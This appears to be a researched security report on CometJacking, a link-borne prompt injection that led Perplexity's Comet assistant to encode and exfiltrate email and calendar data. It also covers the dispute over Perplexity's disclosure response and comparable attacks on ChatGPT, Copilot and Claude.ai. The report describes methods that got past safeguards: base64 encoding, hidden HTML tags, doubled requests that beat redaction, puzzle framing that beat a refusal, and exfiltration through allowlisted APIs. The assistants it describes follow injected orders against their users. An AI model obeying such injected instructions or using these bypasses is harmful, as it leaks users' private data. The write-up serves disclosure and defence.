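A check could treat any encoded text as suspicious, whatever its content. Base64 looks odd, as the long unbroken string above shows. In *MIRAGE*, Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on a mixture of 1,050 ordinary answers and answers that an injected instruction had forced a model to write in one of eight encodings, including base64. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a random encoded answer as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

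Counting the share of digits in the text scored 0.874, which is respectable for such a crude test. A more sophisticated measure, of how improbable the text looks to a language model, scored only 0.518. The researchers also trained a classifier on some kinds of encoding and tested it on others. Its average was 0.846, but on one unfamiliar kind it fell to 0.295, which means that it usually found the encoded text *less* suspicious than the ordinary text. (Base64 was not in this second test.)

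The digit count would probably do worse in a real browser. The ordinary answers in the experiment were replies to everyday requests, but web traffic contains a lot of harmless base64, such as small images and the tokens that keep people logged in. A filter that blocked all base64 would break many websites.

Revankar and colleagues' own solution monitors the model's internal activity while the model works, because encoding data leaves similar traces there whatever the encoding. It scored 0.918 in 126 test scenarios with an agent that had tools for email, files and code. A company that rents its model from someone else can't use this approach, because it requires access to the model's internals. The results also depend heavily on the model. On harmless tasks involving encodings, the false-alarm rate was zero with one model and 100% with another.

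Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, compared filters that check a model's answers for leaked credentials and found that several encodings weakened them. Their experiments left out data that a model passes directly to a tool, and they call this gap a "severe structural blind spot" in their own prototype. CometJacking used that route to pass the private data into a Python program, so a filter that checked only the assistant's visible answers could have missed it even in plain text.

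### Catching the order to encode

The LayerX prompt itself was in plain English, and software could in principle have recognised it before the assistant touched any data. Companies sell or give away detectors for this purpose. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three, one from the security company ProtectAI and two from Meta. He adjusted each to wrongly flag about 1% of a set of harmless prompts, then gave it emails and tables with an instruction added at the end. In 150 of these, the instruction told the model to change the form of its output, for example by encoding it in base64, reversing it or translating it. The detectors missed 69%, 69% and 97% of this group, and rated the ones they missed as almost certainly harmless.

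The reason seems to be that the detectors respond more to harmful wording than to the presence of a foreign instruction. A request to encode something in base64 isn't harmful in itself. The ProtectAI detector gave such instructions an average attack probability of 0.52 alone and 0.07 inside an ordinary document. LayerX's prompt arrived alone in a link, so that detector might have done better against it than the 69% suggests. Meta's two detectors gave the instructions less than 0.05 even alone. None of Biswas's figures is for a prompt quite like LayerX's, which also told the assistant to send the result to a stranger's server and might have been given a higher probability for that reason.

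A detector can do much better when it is told what to look for. Rahman and Kim asked a small language model whether a page contained an instruction to disclose, sign, encode or transmit a secret. It flagged all 80 pages with disguised requests and all 30 that asked for the encodings their output check had missed, with no false alarms on clean pages. They regard this as an upper limit because they had described the attack to the detector in advance.

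Attackers can also reword their prompts, but this can make the prompts less effective. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a test with 1,440 jailbreak prompts, which try to make a model break its safety rules. A program replaced words with synonyms until each prompt no longer resembled known attacks, or until it had tried 20 times. Of the reworded prompts, 16.1% got past the first filter and 3.3% got past the second, but only 1.4% had the intended effect on the model. The original prompts had succeeded 4.9% of the time, so the rewording seems to have made them less effective. Rewording would probably weaken LayerX's prompt less, because it is a plain list of tasks and doesn't depend on particular wording.

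A prefilled-prompt link arrives as the user's own request, so a detector can't flag it just for containing an instruction. It can't flag every mention of base64 either, since a programmer might ask for it. The detector would have to flag requests that combine private data, an encoding and an unfamiliar destination.

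## What the attacker needed from a single click

For the attack to work, a Comet user had to open the crafted link. The user's browser and accounts also had to be in a certain state, or there would have been nothing to steal. LayerX presents the click as the only thing the attacker had to bring about.

### The conditions

LayerX's post states some of the conditions outright, and the rest follow from how Comet works.

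| Condition | Stated or inferred |
| --- | --- |
| The victim opens the link, or something opens it for them | Stated |
| The link opens in Comet | Stated |
| The victim is signed in to Perplexity | Inferred, because memory and connectors belong to an account |
| The victim has connected an account such as Gmail, or has let the assistant handle private material | Stated |
| The prompt runs without the victim pressing enter | Implied, because the post says the attack begins with the click |
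| The assistant reads and sends the data without asking for approval | Inferred, because the post mentions no such request |

Whether a link opens in Comet depends on where the victim clicks it. A link in webmail opens in the same browser as the webmail, but a separate mail program opens links in the computer's default browser. A Comet user who had kept Chrome as the default would have opened a link from a mail program in Chrome. The attack might still have worked, because Perplexity's search links also work in other browsers. A victim signed in to Perplexity in Chrome would have started a conversation in the same account, presumably with the same connectors. If Perplexity's servers also ran the Python program, Comet may have contributed little to the theft. LayerX reports tests only on Comet, so this is a guess.

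How much a victim could lose depended on how they had used the assistant. Connecting a Gmail account exposed the mailbox. A user who had connected nothing could still lose whatever the assistant had stored in its memory, though someone who had just installed Comet and only read the news in it had little to lose. A crafted link might also have reached Gmail without a connector, since Trail of Bits got the assistant in through the user's existing login, but LayerX doesn't report trying this.

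The assistant plausibly didn't ask for approval, since the AI Agent Index reports no observed case in which it did.

An attacker wouldn't normally know which recipients met the conditions, and the recipients' employers may not know either. LayerX's chief executive, Eshed, told Security Boulevard that security teams should start identifying which AI browsers were on their company's machines and which applications those browsers could reach. A mass mailing carries a risk for the attacker, because people without Comet would land on a Perplexity page showing an odd request, and one of them might report it.

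### How the link could reach the victim

LayerX says an attacker could deliver the link through email, a malicious website or a browser extension, and that a user might be "silently redirected" to it. CyberInsider also mentions chat messages.

With a redirect, an attacker doesn't need the user to click the crafted link itself. When a browser requests a page, the server can reply with a different address, which the browser then opens immediately. A script in a page can do the same. An attacker could therefore send a link to a page about parking fines that forwards the browser to the crafted Perplexity address, giving the user no chance to inspect that address first. If the attacker had tampered with a site the user already visits, the user wouldn't have to click anything the attacker sent. The browser would normally still attach its Perplexity cookies, because it treats this kind of forwarding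 as a visit to Perplexity's site.

LayerX describes both of its demonstrations, the email theft and the calendar theft, as starting from a link. It does not report testing a redirect, but a redirect probably would have worked, since Perplexity's server receives the same address either way.

The extension route needs more preparation, because the user must first install the extension. An extension that can read every page the user visits would not need CometJacking, because it could copy the mail from the Gmail page. But Chromium lets extensions open new tabs without any special permission, so an extension that requested no alarming permissions at installation could have opened the crafted link by itself and used the assistant to read the mail.

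### "One click", "no user interaction" and "zero-click"

Press reports differ on how much the victim had to do. LayerX's Levy told The Hacker News that the attack could take the data "in one click", and ThaiCERT put "A Single Click" in the title of its notice. According to the news report that Schneier quotes, a realistic attack requires no user interaction, and the attacker need only expose people to the link. CyberInsider warns of "zero-click" attacks, though the same article describes a demonstration that began with a click. It attributes the warning to LayerX, whose own post never uses the term.

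The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard scale for rating the severity of software flaws, includes a measure of what the user must do for an attack to work. CERT/CC's *User Interaction* defines its three values. "None" means the attacker can exploit the flaw without the user doing anything. "Passive" means the user must have some limited interaction with the vulnerable system and the attacker's material. "Active" means the user must perform specific, conscious actions, or do something that undermines the system's protections.

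CometJacking doesn't qualify for "none", because an unopened link does nothing. A redirect from a familiar website fits "passive" well. Assessors could argue for either "passive" or "active" for an emailed link, because the victim consciously clicks it but doesn't knowingly give the assistant an order.

"One click" is the right label for what LayerX demonstrated. With a redirect, the user only has to visit a page. The phrase "no user interaction" is defensible only if it means that the user had nothing more to do after opening the link. "Zero-click" is misleading because security researchers generally reserve it for attacks that succeed as soon as a message arrives, as some attacks on phones do. The version of CometJacking that uses the extension comes closest to that, but the user must already have installed the extension.

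### What the attacker could do without

The attacker didn't need a password, because the victim had already logged in and authorised the connectors. In ordinary phishing, the click only takes the victim to a forged login page, and the theft depends on what they type there. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues recommend two technical defences against this: hardware multi-factor authentication, which requires a physical device as well as a password, and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct domain. Both protect the login itself, so neither would have stopped CometJacking.

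The attacker also didn't need malware. The victim downloads no attachment and installs no program, so antivirus software has nothing to scan. Nor does the attack exploit a programming error in Chromium. Eshed told Security Boulevard that attacks on browsers had largely disappeared because browser makers had built protections into the core software. He told Perrigo that he expected some kinds that had nearly disappeared to return. In CometJacking, all those built-in protections could have worked without stopping the assistant from following the prompt.

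LayerX emphasises that the attack needs no malicious page content. This is true when the victim clicks a direct link. An attacker who uses a redirect needs a page or server to forward the browser, but it need not contain any instructions for the assistant. In every version, the attacker needs a server to receive the data.

### A link to a genuine address

LayerX's account implies that the crafted link led to Perplexity's own domain, which would have made it harder to recognise as dangerous. Mail filters partly check whether a link's domain is newly registered, imitates a well-known name or has a history of criminal use. None of these applies to Perplexity's domain, and a company whose employees use Perplexity could hardly block it.

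Some filters, including Microsoft's Office 365, also open links to see where they lead. The security staff in the study by Ho and colleagues had to configure Office 365 to exempt their simulated phishing links. A filter that opened a CometJacking link would not have been signed in as the victim, so it would have reached an ordinary Perplexity page with no private data to send. It could have detected the attack only by interpreting the prompt.

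Trained users have a similar problem. Common advice is to check where a link leads before clicking and to distrust misspelt or unfamiliar domains. This link passes both tests. The instructions come later in the address, where percent-encoding makes them look much like the tracking codes in many newsletter links. Programs also often cut long addresses short, which can hide the instructions. Other parts of the email could still give the attacker away, for example an unknown sender or an implausible story.

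A redirect hides the prompt from anyone who inspects the link in the email, but the link now leads to another domain first, which a filter can check as usual.

### What the victim would see

According to LayerX, the attack looks to the user like a harmless question to the assistant. Someone expecting a shared document would instead see Perplexity open and start working on a request. That is odd but not obviously alarming, since "Summarize with AI" buttons open much the same screen. An attacker could also lead the user to expect this screen by describing the link as an AI summary of yesterday's meeting.

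LayerX's claim is less convincing if the user reads the screen. Perplexity normally shows the user's question at the top of the conversation. If it did so here, the victim could have seen an instruction to encode their email and send it to an unfamiliar address. LayerX doesn't say in its post whether the prompt was visible. The user could also stop the assistant from the sidebar, but they would have to act quickly, because it starts working while they are still wondering why Perplexity has opened.

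LayerX claims that the user notices nothing, and later research on Comet makes this more believable. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes a calendar invitation that made the assistant read a file on the user's computer and send its contents to an outside website. In one version, Comet displayed a warning after the data had been sent. In another, the assistant worked in the background while the calendar stayed on the screen, and no warning appeared. These tests used an invitation rather than a prefilled-prompt link, so they don't show what LayerX's victim would have seen.

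### Hidden page text and calendar invitations

The three attacks on Comet required different actions from the user.

| Attack | Where the attacker's text is | What the user does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CometJacking | In the query string of a link | Opens the link, or a page that redirects to it |
| Hidden page text | In a web page or a comment on it | Visits the page and asks for a summary |
| Zenity's invitation | In the description of a calendar event | Asks Comet to accept the meeting |

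In a demonstration on Reddit, Chaikin and Sahib hid instructions in a comment behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until the reader clicks on it. When the user visited the page and pressed Comet's summarise button, the assistant looked up the user's email address on Perplexity's account page, requested a one-time login code, read the code in Gmail and posted both the address and the code as a reply to the comment. The user did nothing more after pressing the button, but the attack would not have affected someone who only read the page.

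Zenity Labs calls its attack "zero-click", but it starts only when the user asks Comet to accept the meeting. The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that the attack needs no interaction after that request, and that the researchers used a second version to take passwords from a 1Password vault that was open in the browser.

Zenity's invitation began with plausible details of a job interview, followed by many empty lines and then the instructions. A person skimming it would see only the interview, but the assistant read the whole text. The instructions also had to work with whatever words the victim used to accept the meeting, so the researchers set up two Google accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim, and revised the text until it worked reliably with a range of ordinary requests. A CometJacking attacker could test on a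 private account in the same way and had less variation in wording to plan for, because the link also supplied the request.

How easy each attack is to carry out depends on more than the number of actions the user must take. People who ask for a summary or accept a meeting are using the assistant for its normal purpose, and may do so many times a day. CometJacking requires the user to open a link from outside, which many people have learned to be wary of, but the user doesn't have to be using the assistant at the time. Someone who connected Gmail months ago and has never asked for a page summary is safe from hidden page text but still exposed to a crafted link.

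### How often people click

Perplexity told Perrigo that nobody had exploited the flaw, so there are no figures for how many people would open such a link. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues gives an idea of how readily employees click links in general. Over eight months in 2023, UC San Diego Health sent its staff simulated phishing emails, about one a month, using ten different messages. The analysis covers 19,789 employees and counts a click on the link as a failure, whatever the person did next.

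The click rate depended heavily on the message. A link about their Outlook password got 1.82% of recipients to click, while one about a change to the vacation policy got 30.80%. A message about a shared Microsoft document, which is closer to what a CometJacking attacker might write, got 8.99%. On average, about one in eight emails led to a click.

In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked a link in a phishing email, and by the end of the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. Hundreds of people who had ignored seven emails clicked on the eighth. Employees who received training after a mistake had a failure rate only 1.7 percentage points lower, on average, than those who did not. A third closed the training page immediately, according to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*.

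These rates don't transfer directly to CometJacking. They come from a single healthcare organisation, whose security staff had set the mail filter to let the messages through. In each of two months, they misconfigured the filter for one group, and Office 365 quarantined nearly all of that group's messages. The click rates therefore apply to emails that reach the inbox, and filters would block some of a real attacker's emails.

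Most people who clicked would not have met the other conditions. The expected number of victims is the number of delivered emails multiplied by the click rate, the share of clickers whose browser and accounts are in the right state, and the share of attempts in which the assistant complies. Suppose an attacker gets 10,000 emails into inboxes, 10% of recipients click, and 2% of those use Comet with a connected mailbox. That puts 20 people at risk. The 2% is invented, and LayerX gives no success rate for estimating how many of the 20 would lose data.

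In one respect, the study fits CometJacking better than the password theft it was partly designed to imitate. The researchers note that people who click might still not enter their password on the next page, which the study did not measure. CometJacking requires only the click, so a click rate comes closer to measuring everything the victim has to do.

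## Perplexity's rejection of the report and its later patch

LayerX reported the attack to Perplexity more than five weeks before disclosing it publicly. Perplexity rejected the finding, then said three days after the public disclosure that it had fixed the flaw. The two companies' accounts partly conflict, and neither has published their correspondence.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 27 August | LayerX reports the prompt injection to Perplexity |
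| 28 August | LayerX reports the data exfiltration separately |
| Unknown, before 4 October | Perplexity closes both reports as Not Applicable |
| 4 October | LayerX publishes its post |
| 7 October | TIME publishes Perplexity's claim to have patched the issue |

CyberInsider describes two reports, but LayerX gives only the first date and writes as if it had submitted only one. Perrigo wrote on 7 October that LayerX had informed Perplexity "last month" (September), which looks like a mistake.

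In its reply, Perplexity called the finding "a simple prompt injection, which is not leading to any impact". Public accounts of this reply seem to come from LayerX, and PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* says Perplexity "allegedly" gave it. But Perplexity could have denied giving this reply when it spoke to TIME, and Perrigo reports no denial.

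### The label Not Applicable

Many software companies run bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for reporting security flaws. Reviewers close each report with a standard label, such as "Not Applicable". HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which host such programmes, define that label differently, and it isn't clear whether Perplexity handled LayerX's reports through either of them.

HackerOne's *Report states* reserves the label for reports that contain no valid reproducible issue and demonstrate no security implications. It also asks the security team to explain why the report was invalid. Bugcrowd's *Understanding substates* uses the label more narrowly, for submissions that don't apply to the product. Bugcrowd has separate labels for attacks the reviewer can't reproduce from the information given (Not Reproducible) and valid findings that the company rejects as an acceptable risk (Informational).

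If Perplexity was following Bugcrowd's definitions, a reviewer who couldn't understand LayerX's report should have marked it Not Reproducible. Under HackerOne's definitions, Not Applicable would have been a reasonable choice for a confusing report. We therefore can't tell from the label alone whether the reviewer misunderstood the attack or understood it and thought it harmless. The reply suggests the second explanation, at least in part, since the reviewer recognised a prompt injection and gave an opinion on its consequences.

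### Perplexity's statement to TIME

A Perplexity spokesperson gave Perrigo a different explanation, saying that LayerX's bug report had been poorly worded and that LayerX had not responded to requests for clarification. The spokesperson said that Perplexity "later identified the issue independently and patched it" and that the vulnerability was never exploited. The spokesperson also thanked the researchers who take part in the bounty programme and said the company was working to prevent "these types of miscommunication".

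The complaint about wording is believable. The sample prompt in LayerX's post contains the misspellings "Calender" and "SUMMERIZE" and introduces an English sentence as Python code. If LayerX wrote its August reports the same way, a reviewer could well have struggled with them.

Perplexity's claim that LayerX left its questions unanswered is harder to assess. LayerX doesn't mention any such questions in its post, and it doesn't appear to have answered the accusation publicly. Perplexity also didn't say when it asked. If it asked in early September and closed the reports after weeks of silence, LayerX shares the blame. But if it closed them first and invited more detail afterwards, the reviewer had already judged the impact without it.

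*CometJacking* (Hake, 2025), an article on a marketing site, attributes a different version of the statement to TIME. In it, the spokesperson calls the report "vague" and says "No evidence of exploitation was found." Those sentences are not in Perrigo's article. The altered version omits the accusation that LayerX ignored questions and replaces a flat denial of exploitation with the more cautious claim that Perplexity had found no sign of it.

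On the day LayerX released its findings, Security Boulevard published a third account of Perplexity's position, reporting that the company regarded the problem as a weakness "beyond its control to remediate". The article quotes nobody at Perplexity, and its other information about the attack comes from LayerX's chief executive, Eshed, so that description may be his summary of the rejection or the reporter's.

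Taken literally, that account fits poorly with the other two, because Perplexity would have had nothing to remedy if it saw no impact, and couldn't have patched a flaw it was unable to remedy. Perplexity may have meant that nobody knows how to make a language model immune to prompt injection, which many researchers would accept. It could still have blocked the specific attack LayerX used, for instance by changing how its servers handled the `collection` parameter.

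### Whether the attack had a security impact

Perplexity's rejection relies on a distinction between injecting a prompt and causing harm with it, which is sound in itself. An injected prompt does harm only if the assistant then does something harmful. A link that makes the assistant write an unwanted poem is a nuisance. Google drew a similar line in the new bounty rules for its AI products, announced in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the programme excludes prompt injections as such but includes attacks that leak sensitive information without the user's approval, for which Google pays up to $15,000.

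Splitting the problem into two reports may have hidden the harm. A reviewer who read only the first might have seen a link that put words into the assistant's prompt, which Perplexity designed its links to do. The second report alone might have seemed to describe a way to make the assistant encode private data and send it to a server, which isn't an attack if the user gives the order, since people may send their own mail anywhere. The danger is obvious only when the two are combined, because an outsider can then give that order through a link.

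A reviewer also needs to reproduce the attack, and Comet's behaviour could vary between attempts. ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) describes tests in which a security company hid instructions in web pages and Google Docs. The first few attempts failed. The hidden prompts began to work only after Comet had limited the testers for sending too many requests, and they kept working after the rate-limit warnings stopped. The testers suspected that Comet had switched to a different model but could not check. In some conditions, the same hidden text produced different responses in later conversations. In an early version of the Google Docs attack, the assistant refused to summarise the document until the tester added "please" to the request.

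Someone at Perplexity could therefore have tried LayerX's link a few times, watched the assistant refuse, and concluded in good faith that nothing was wrong. OpenAI (2026) addresses this problem in the rules of a bounty programme launched in March 2026. A prompt injection that makes an agent leak a user's sensitive information qualifies only if it works at least half the time. LayerX's attack clearly involves this kind of harm, but LayerX published no success rate, so it is unknown whether the attack would have met the 50% requirement.

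LayerX's case is simpler because its two demonstrations ended with email and calendar data on its own server. An outsider obtaining private messages without permission is a loss of confidentiality, which information security exists to prevent, along with tampering and loss of service. The leak counts even if the victim suffers no further loss, such as stolen money. The Google and OpenAI rules both treat such a leak as a valid finding. Both companies published their rules after LayerX's reports, so Perplexity's reviewer couldn't have consulted them, but the principle is much older.

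The argument that the reports were separate also has a weakness. The same company submitted both, one day apart, about the same browser, and the second was about data exfiltration, which is itself an impact. Perplexity also had good reason to connect them, since Trail of Bits had shown before Comet's launch that injected instructions could extract a user's Gmail messages.

Perplexity had recently taken a similar report seriously. Swipe Insight's *Perplexity Comet AI browser vulnerable to indirect prompt injection attack* reproduces the timeline of the Reddit attack that Chaikin and Sahib described. Brave reported it on 25 July, and Perplexity made a first fix two days later. That attack was also a prompt injection, and it gave the attacker control of the victim's Perplexity account. So Perplexity did not dismiss every prompt injection as harmless, at least when the report clearly demonstrated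 what an attacker could gain.

LayerX's post doesn't make clear what it demonstrated to Perplexity in August. It describes the email and calendar thefts but doesn't date them or say whether the reports included a recording or a working link for each. LayerX writes that it submitted "its findings", which suggests that Perplexity received essentially what LayerX later published. If so, closing the second report as Not Applicable was a serious mistake. But the reviewer had much less evidence if LayerX sent only a description of how data might leave the browser and built the demonstrations in September.

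ActiveFence's experience makes it more likely that Perplexity made a mistake. ActiveFence used hidden instructions to make the assistant falsely tell the user that they had run out of free requests. The notice linked to a fake upgrade page designed to collect payment details. ActiveFence submitted this to Perplexity's bounty programme on 16 September, and Perplexity marked it "non-applicable" nine days later. On 9 October, three days after ActiveFence published its findings, Perplexity reclassified the report as an injection of Markdown or HTML (codes for formatting text and links) and raised its severity. ActiveFence then took its post down for four days to give Perplexity time to fix the problem.

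Perplexity therefore rejected at least two valid findings about Comet within a few weeks and changed its position on each within days of publication. Poor wording by LayerX can't explain why Perplexity rejected ActiveFence's report. An overworked or inexperienced review team could explain both rejections, as could a habit of treating prompt injection as a known limitation. ActiveFence's attack, though, depended on the user clicking the link and typing in payment details, so initially rejecting that report is somewhat easier to defend than rejecting one about stolen mail.

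Both companies had a commercial interest in how people saw the episode. LayerX's was tied to Comet, since LayerX (2025) had announced on 23 July that it was the first company of its kind to support the browser. These interests explain the tone of both companies' statements but do little to settle who was right about the reports.

### Whether the patch concedes the point

The patch is not necessarily an admission that LayerX was right, because companies also change software to remove a small risk, satisfy customers or end bad publicity. In a dispute later in 2025, Perplexity appeared to fix a problem while denying that it was dangerous. The security company SquareX reported that a hidden programming interface in Comet could let an attacker run commands on the user's computer. According to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*, Perplexity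 called the claims "entirely false" and said that the technique required developer mode, the user's consent and a manually installed extension. SquareX replied that Perplexity had silently updated Comet after the demonstration and that outside researchers had reproduced the attack. It told SecurityWeek that the patch was "excellent news from a security perspective".

In Perrigo's account, Perplexity's spokesperson complained about how LayerX had explained the problem, but did not repeat that the attack had no impact or argue that LayerX had exaggerated. Blaming a "miscommunication" for the rejection makes little sense unless a clearer report would have led to a different decision. The denial that anyone had exploited the vulnerability also implies that somebody could have. Perplexity's explanation for the patch is therefore better evidence of a real flaw than the patch itself.

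Perplexity's concession didn't confirm that the assistant could copy a whole mailbox, or that the flaw was as severe as LayerX claimed. "The issue" might mean the complete attack, or only the effect of an unknown `collection` value, the automatic running of prompts from links, or the failure to recognise base64. Fixing any one of these three parts could have stopped LayerX's demonstration without fixing the others.

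### When the patch arrived and whether it worked

Perplexity told TIME that it had identified the issue "later", so it presumably patched the flaw between LayerX's reports in late August and the 7 October article. No more precise date or release note is publicly known, though a change made only on Perplexity's servers would not have needed a release note.

The date of the fix affects whether Perplexity's claim to have found the flaw "independently" is believable. If its engineers found and fixed the flaw in September, they might have done so without LayerX's help, although the company already had LayerX's reports. If they did it between 4 and 7 October, they could have read LayerX's public description of the attack, and the claim would be hard to believe. According to CyberInsider, LayerX maintained at publication that Comet's users were exposed with no mitigation in place. This seems to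 favour the later date, but LayerX may have based the statement on Perplexity's rejection alone. It doesn't say whether it ran the attack again before publishing.

There is no known independent test of the patch. Such a test would have been worthwhile, because Perplexity's first fix for the Reddit attack was incomplete. Brave tested that fix on 28 July, found that the problem remained and sent further details. That vulnerability appeared to be patched on 13 August.

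LayerX does retest patches. In May 2026, Anthropic fixed a flaw that LayerX had found in Claude in Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's assistant operate the browser. AI Central's *Open Sesame!* reports that LayerX's researchers got around the fix within three hours. They could test that fix in a numbered version, 1.0.70, whereas for Comet they had only a sentence in a magazine. They may have tried the old link and found that it no longer worked, but they have published no result.

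The fix for Zenity Labs' later calendar attack is much better documented. The Decoder reports that Perplexity added code to stop Comet from opening addresses that begin with `file://`, which point to files on the user's computer. The old method of reading local files should therefore fail. Zenity's researchers described the change and praised it. Outsiders can't know what Perplexity changed to address CometJacking or why that attack should no longer work.

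Some later sources might give the impression that the flaw was still open. On 31 October, Amazon (2025) sent Perplexity a legal demand about Comet's use of Amazon's shop and cited CometJacking among reports that the browser "is vulnerable" to attack. However, Amazon's evidence was the article in The Hacker News of 4 October, from before Perplexity announced a patch, and Amazon was in a dispute with Perplexity at the time. The copy of Gispan's post on Akamai's website still ends the story with Not Applicable and doesn't mention a patch, but it is the 2025 text, so this isn't evidence that the attack still works. Staufer and colleagues, writing in February 2026, list attacks through web addresses among Comet's reported vulnerabilities and found no documented third-party testing of the browser. (Trail of Bits published its audit that same month.)

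### Whether anyone exploited the flaw

No victim of CometJacking is publicly known, and LayerX does not claim there was one. Security Boulevard, writing before Perplexity's statement, reported that it was unclear whether criminals had used the technique.

Perplexity was better placed than anyone else to find out. Its servers received the crafted addresses and ran the assistant's conversations, so its engineers could have searched the records for links with unknown `collection` values, or for prompts that asked the assistant to encode mail and send it to an outside server. If the Python programs ran in a cloud sandbox, Perplexity may also have had records of their connections.

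Even so, to establish that the flaw was "never exploited", Perplexity would have needed complete records back to Comet's release in July and a search broad enough to catch attackers who used different wording or a different encoding. The company hasn't described any search. Quite possibly nobody exploited the flaw, since Comet had relatively few users until October and LayerX's method wasn't public. But the lack of complaints is weak evidence, because victims would have been unlikely to report a theft that left their passwords working and their mail in place.

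### Documents that would settle the dispute

LayerX's two August reports, and any recordings attached to them, would show whether Perplexity's reviewer had proof that private data had reached an outside server. Akamai presumably has the reports now. Perplexity's dated replies would show whether it asked for clarification before or after closing the reports, and whether LayerX answered.

Perplexity's internal record of the patch would show when its engineers began work, what they changed and whether they had read LayerX's reports. It would also help if the company said which server records it had searched for signs of exploitation and how far back those records went.

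A new test of Comet would not show conclusively whether the 2025 patch worked, because Perplexity has had a year to change its models and software. If LayerX's link failed today, a later change might be the reason. If it still worked, either the patch was inadequate or a later update had undone it.

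## Prompts carried by links in other assistants

In 2025 and 2026, researchers found that ChatGPT, Claude and several versions of Microsoft's Copilot also accepted prompts that an attacker had prefilled in a link. The earliest of these findings was public before LayerX contacted Perplexity about Comet.

### ChatGPT before CometJacking

On 15 April 2025, the security company Tenable told OpenAI that a link could put a prompt into ChatGPT and run it without the user pressing enter. The link carried the prompt in a parameter named `q`, as Perplexity's links do, and other parameters let the attacker choose the model and make ChatGPT search the web. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) rates the flaw High.

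Tenable doesn't report stealing any data. In one of its examples, the link makes ChatGPT save a standing instruction in its memory, where it could affect the user's later conversations. Tenable also suggests a link that asks ChatGPT to summarize a malicious web page, which supplies the harmful instructions. The prompt in such a link can be short and look innocent, and the attacker doesn't have to wait for the user to ask for a summary.

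The repair took OpenAI 87 days. It released a fix to 1% of users on 22 April and to everyone by 30 April, but Tenable found on 6 May that the problem persisted. Two days later, OpenAI asked Tenable for ideas. On 11 July, three days before Tenable planned to publish, OpenAI said that it had improved `safe_url`, apparently a check on web addresses, and restricted auto-submit using a header that browsers send to indicate where a request came from.

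Tenable planned to publish its advisory on 14 July, six weeks before LayerX first reported its attack to Perplexity. Perplexity's reviewer could therefore have known that a competitor had treated auto-submitted prompts as a flaw worth fixing. But the advisory didn't demonstrate a theft, so it would not have settled whether LayerX's attack did any harm.

### A safeguard that covered only the first request

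*Reprompt* (2026), by the data security company Varonis, describes an attack on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. Varonis cites Tenable and LayerX for earlier work on the `q` parameter. This is weak evidence that LayerX put its prompt in `q` rather than `collection`, though Varonis may have relied on LayerX's post.

The prompt ran when the victim opened the link. It could access the victim's name and location, recently opened files and what Copilot had learned from earlier conversations, even if the victim hadn't connected any outside accounts. The researchers extracted the data by making Copilot open a web address on their own server that contained the data, which the server then logged.

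Copilot had two safeguards against this. It usually refused to open an address unless it had a good reason, and it could remove sensitive data from the address before opening it. The researchers got around the refusal by presenting the task as a puzzle. They then found that Copilot removed sensitive data only from its first request. When they told it to make every request twice, it deleted a test phrase from the first and sent the phrase unchanged in the second.

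Varonis guesses that Microsoft limited the check to make Copilot faster. Comet's check instead missed data encoded in base64, but in both products one extra instruction got past a safeguard that had blocked a plain request.

The link needed to contain only the first instruction. After Copilot's first request, the researchers' server replied with a new instruction, Copilot carried it out, and the server sent another. Inspecting the link afterwards would therefore have revealed only the start of the attack, whereas LayerX's sample prompt named all its targets. The exchange continued even if the victim closed the Copilot tab. The attack could reach only what Copilot Personal could, although Varonis claims that there was no limit to the amount or type of data an attacker could take.

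Varonis reported the attack on 31 August 2025, according to Red Hot Cyber, four days after LayerX's first report to Perplexity. Microsoft patched it 135 days later, on 13 January 2026, according to Windows Central (2026). Varonis confirmed the patch in a post and wrote that the attack did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version. In a statement added to SecurityWeek's *New ‘Reprompt’ Attack Silently Siphons Microsoft Copilot Data*, Microsoft said that its new protections addressed "the scenario described" and that it was working on more against similar techniques.

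### Exits through approved services

Some assistants can connect only to a short list of approved destinations, so they can't send data straight to an attacker's server. Researchers got past such lists in Claude.ai and Microsoft 365 Copilot by finding an approved service that would pass the data on.

Claudy Day is an attack on Claude.ai, Anthropic's assistant. Luz (2026) published it in *Claudy Day* on 18 March 2026 for the company Oasis Security. A link could fill Claude's text box, but the user still had to press enter, so the attacker had to make the prompt look harmless. Luz found that certain HTML tags in the link did not appear in the text box, although Claude received them. An attacker could therefore hide instructions in a tag beside an ordinary question. The hidden text became visible in the conversation only after the user sent it, when Claude might already have acted on it. The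 attack requires the victim to press enter as well as click the link, despite the title of the technical report, *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* (Luz, 2026).

The attack could reach past conversations and Claude's memory without any connectors. In the demonstration, Claude searched the user's history for an earlier prompt about health. Claude could run code in a sandbox that blocked most outside connections but allowed them to Anthropic's API, which lets other programs use Claude and customers store files. The hidden prompt included a key to the attacker's Anthropic account, and Claude uploaded the stolen text to that account. Luz had first considered sending the text to the same account as a prompt, but Anthropic doesn't show customers the content of prompts sent with their keys.

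Another flaw made the link easier to deliver. Anthropic's claude.com domain forwarded visitors to any address written after a certain path. Google requires the domain displayed in an advertisement to match the domain of its link. An attacker could meet that rule with a claude.com link that forwarded people to the crafted prompt. Luz shows a preview of such an advertisement but doesn't report running one in public.

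Anthropic fixed the hidden-text flaw before publication. Luz wrote that the company was still working on the file upload and the forwarding, and that statement remained in the post after an update on 27 May. He doesn't say when he reported to Anthropic, so the time to the first fix is unknown.

SearchLeak targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Reprompt had not affected. Varonis published *SearchLeak* (2026) on 15 June, five months after the Reprompt patch. In a reprint of the post, Taler (2026) says the researchers were surprised that the `q` parameter also worked as a prompt in the enterprise product. The prompt could search the victim's email, calendar and any company files the victim was allowed to open.

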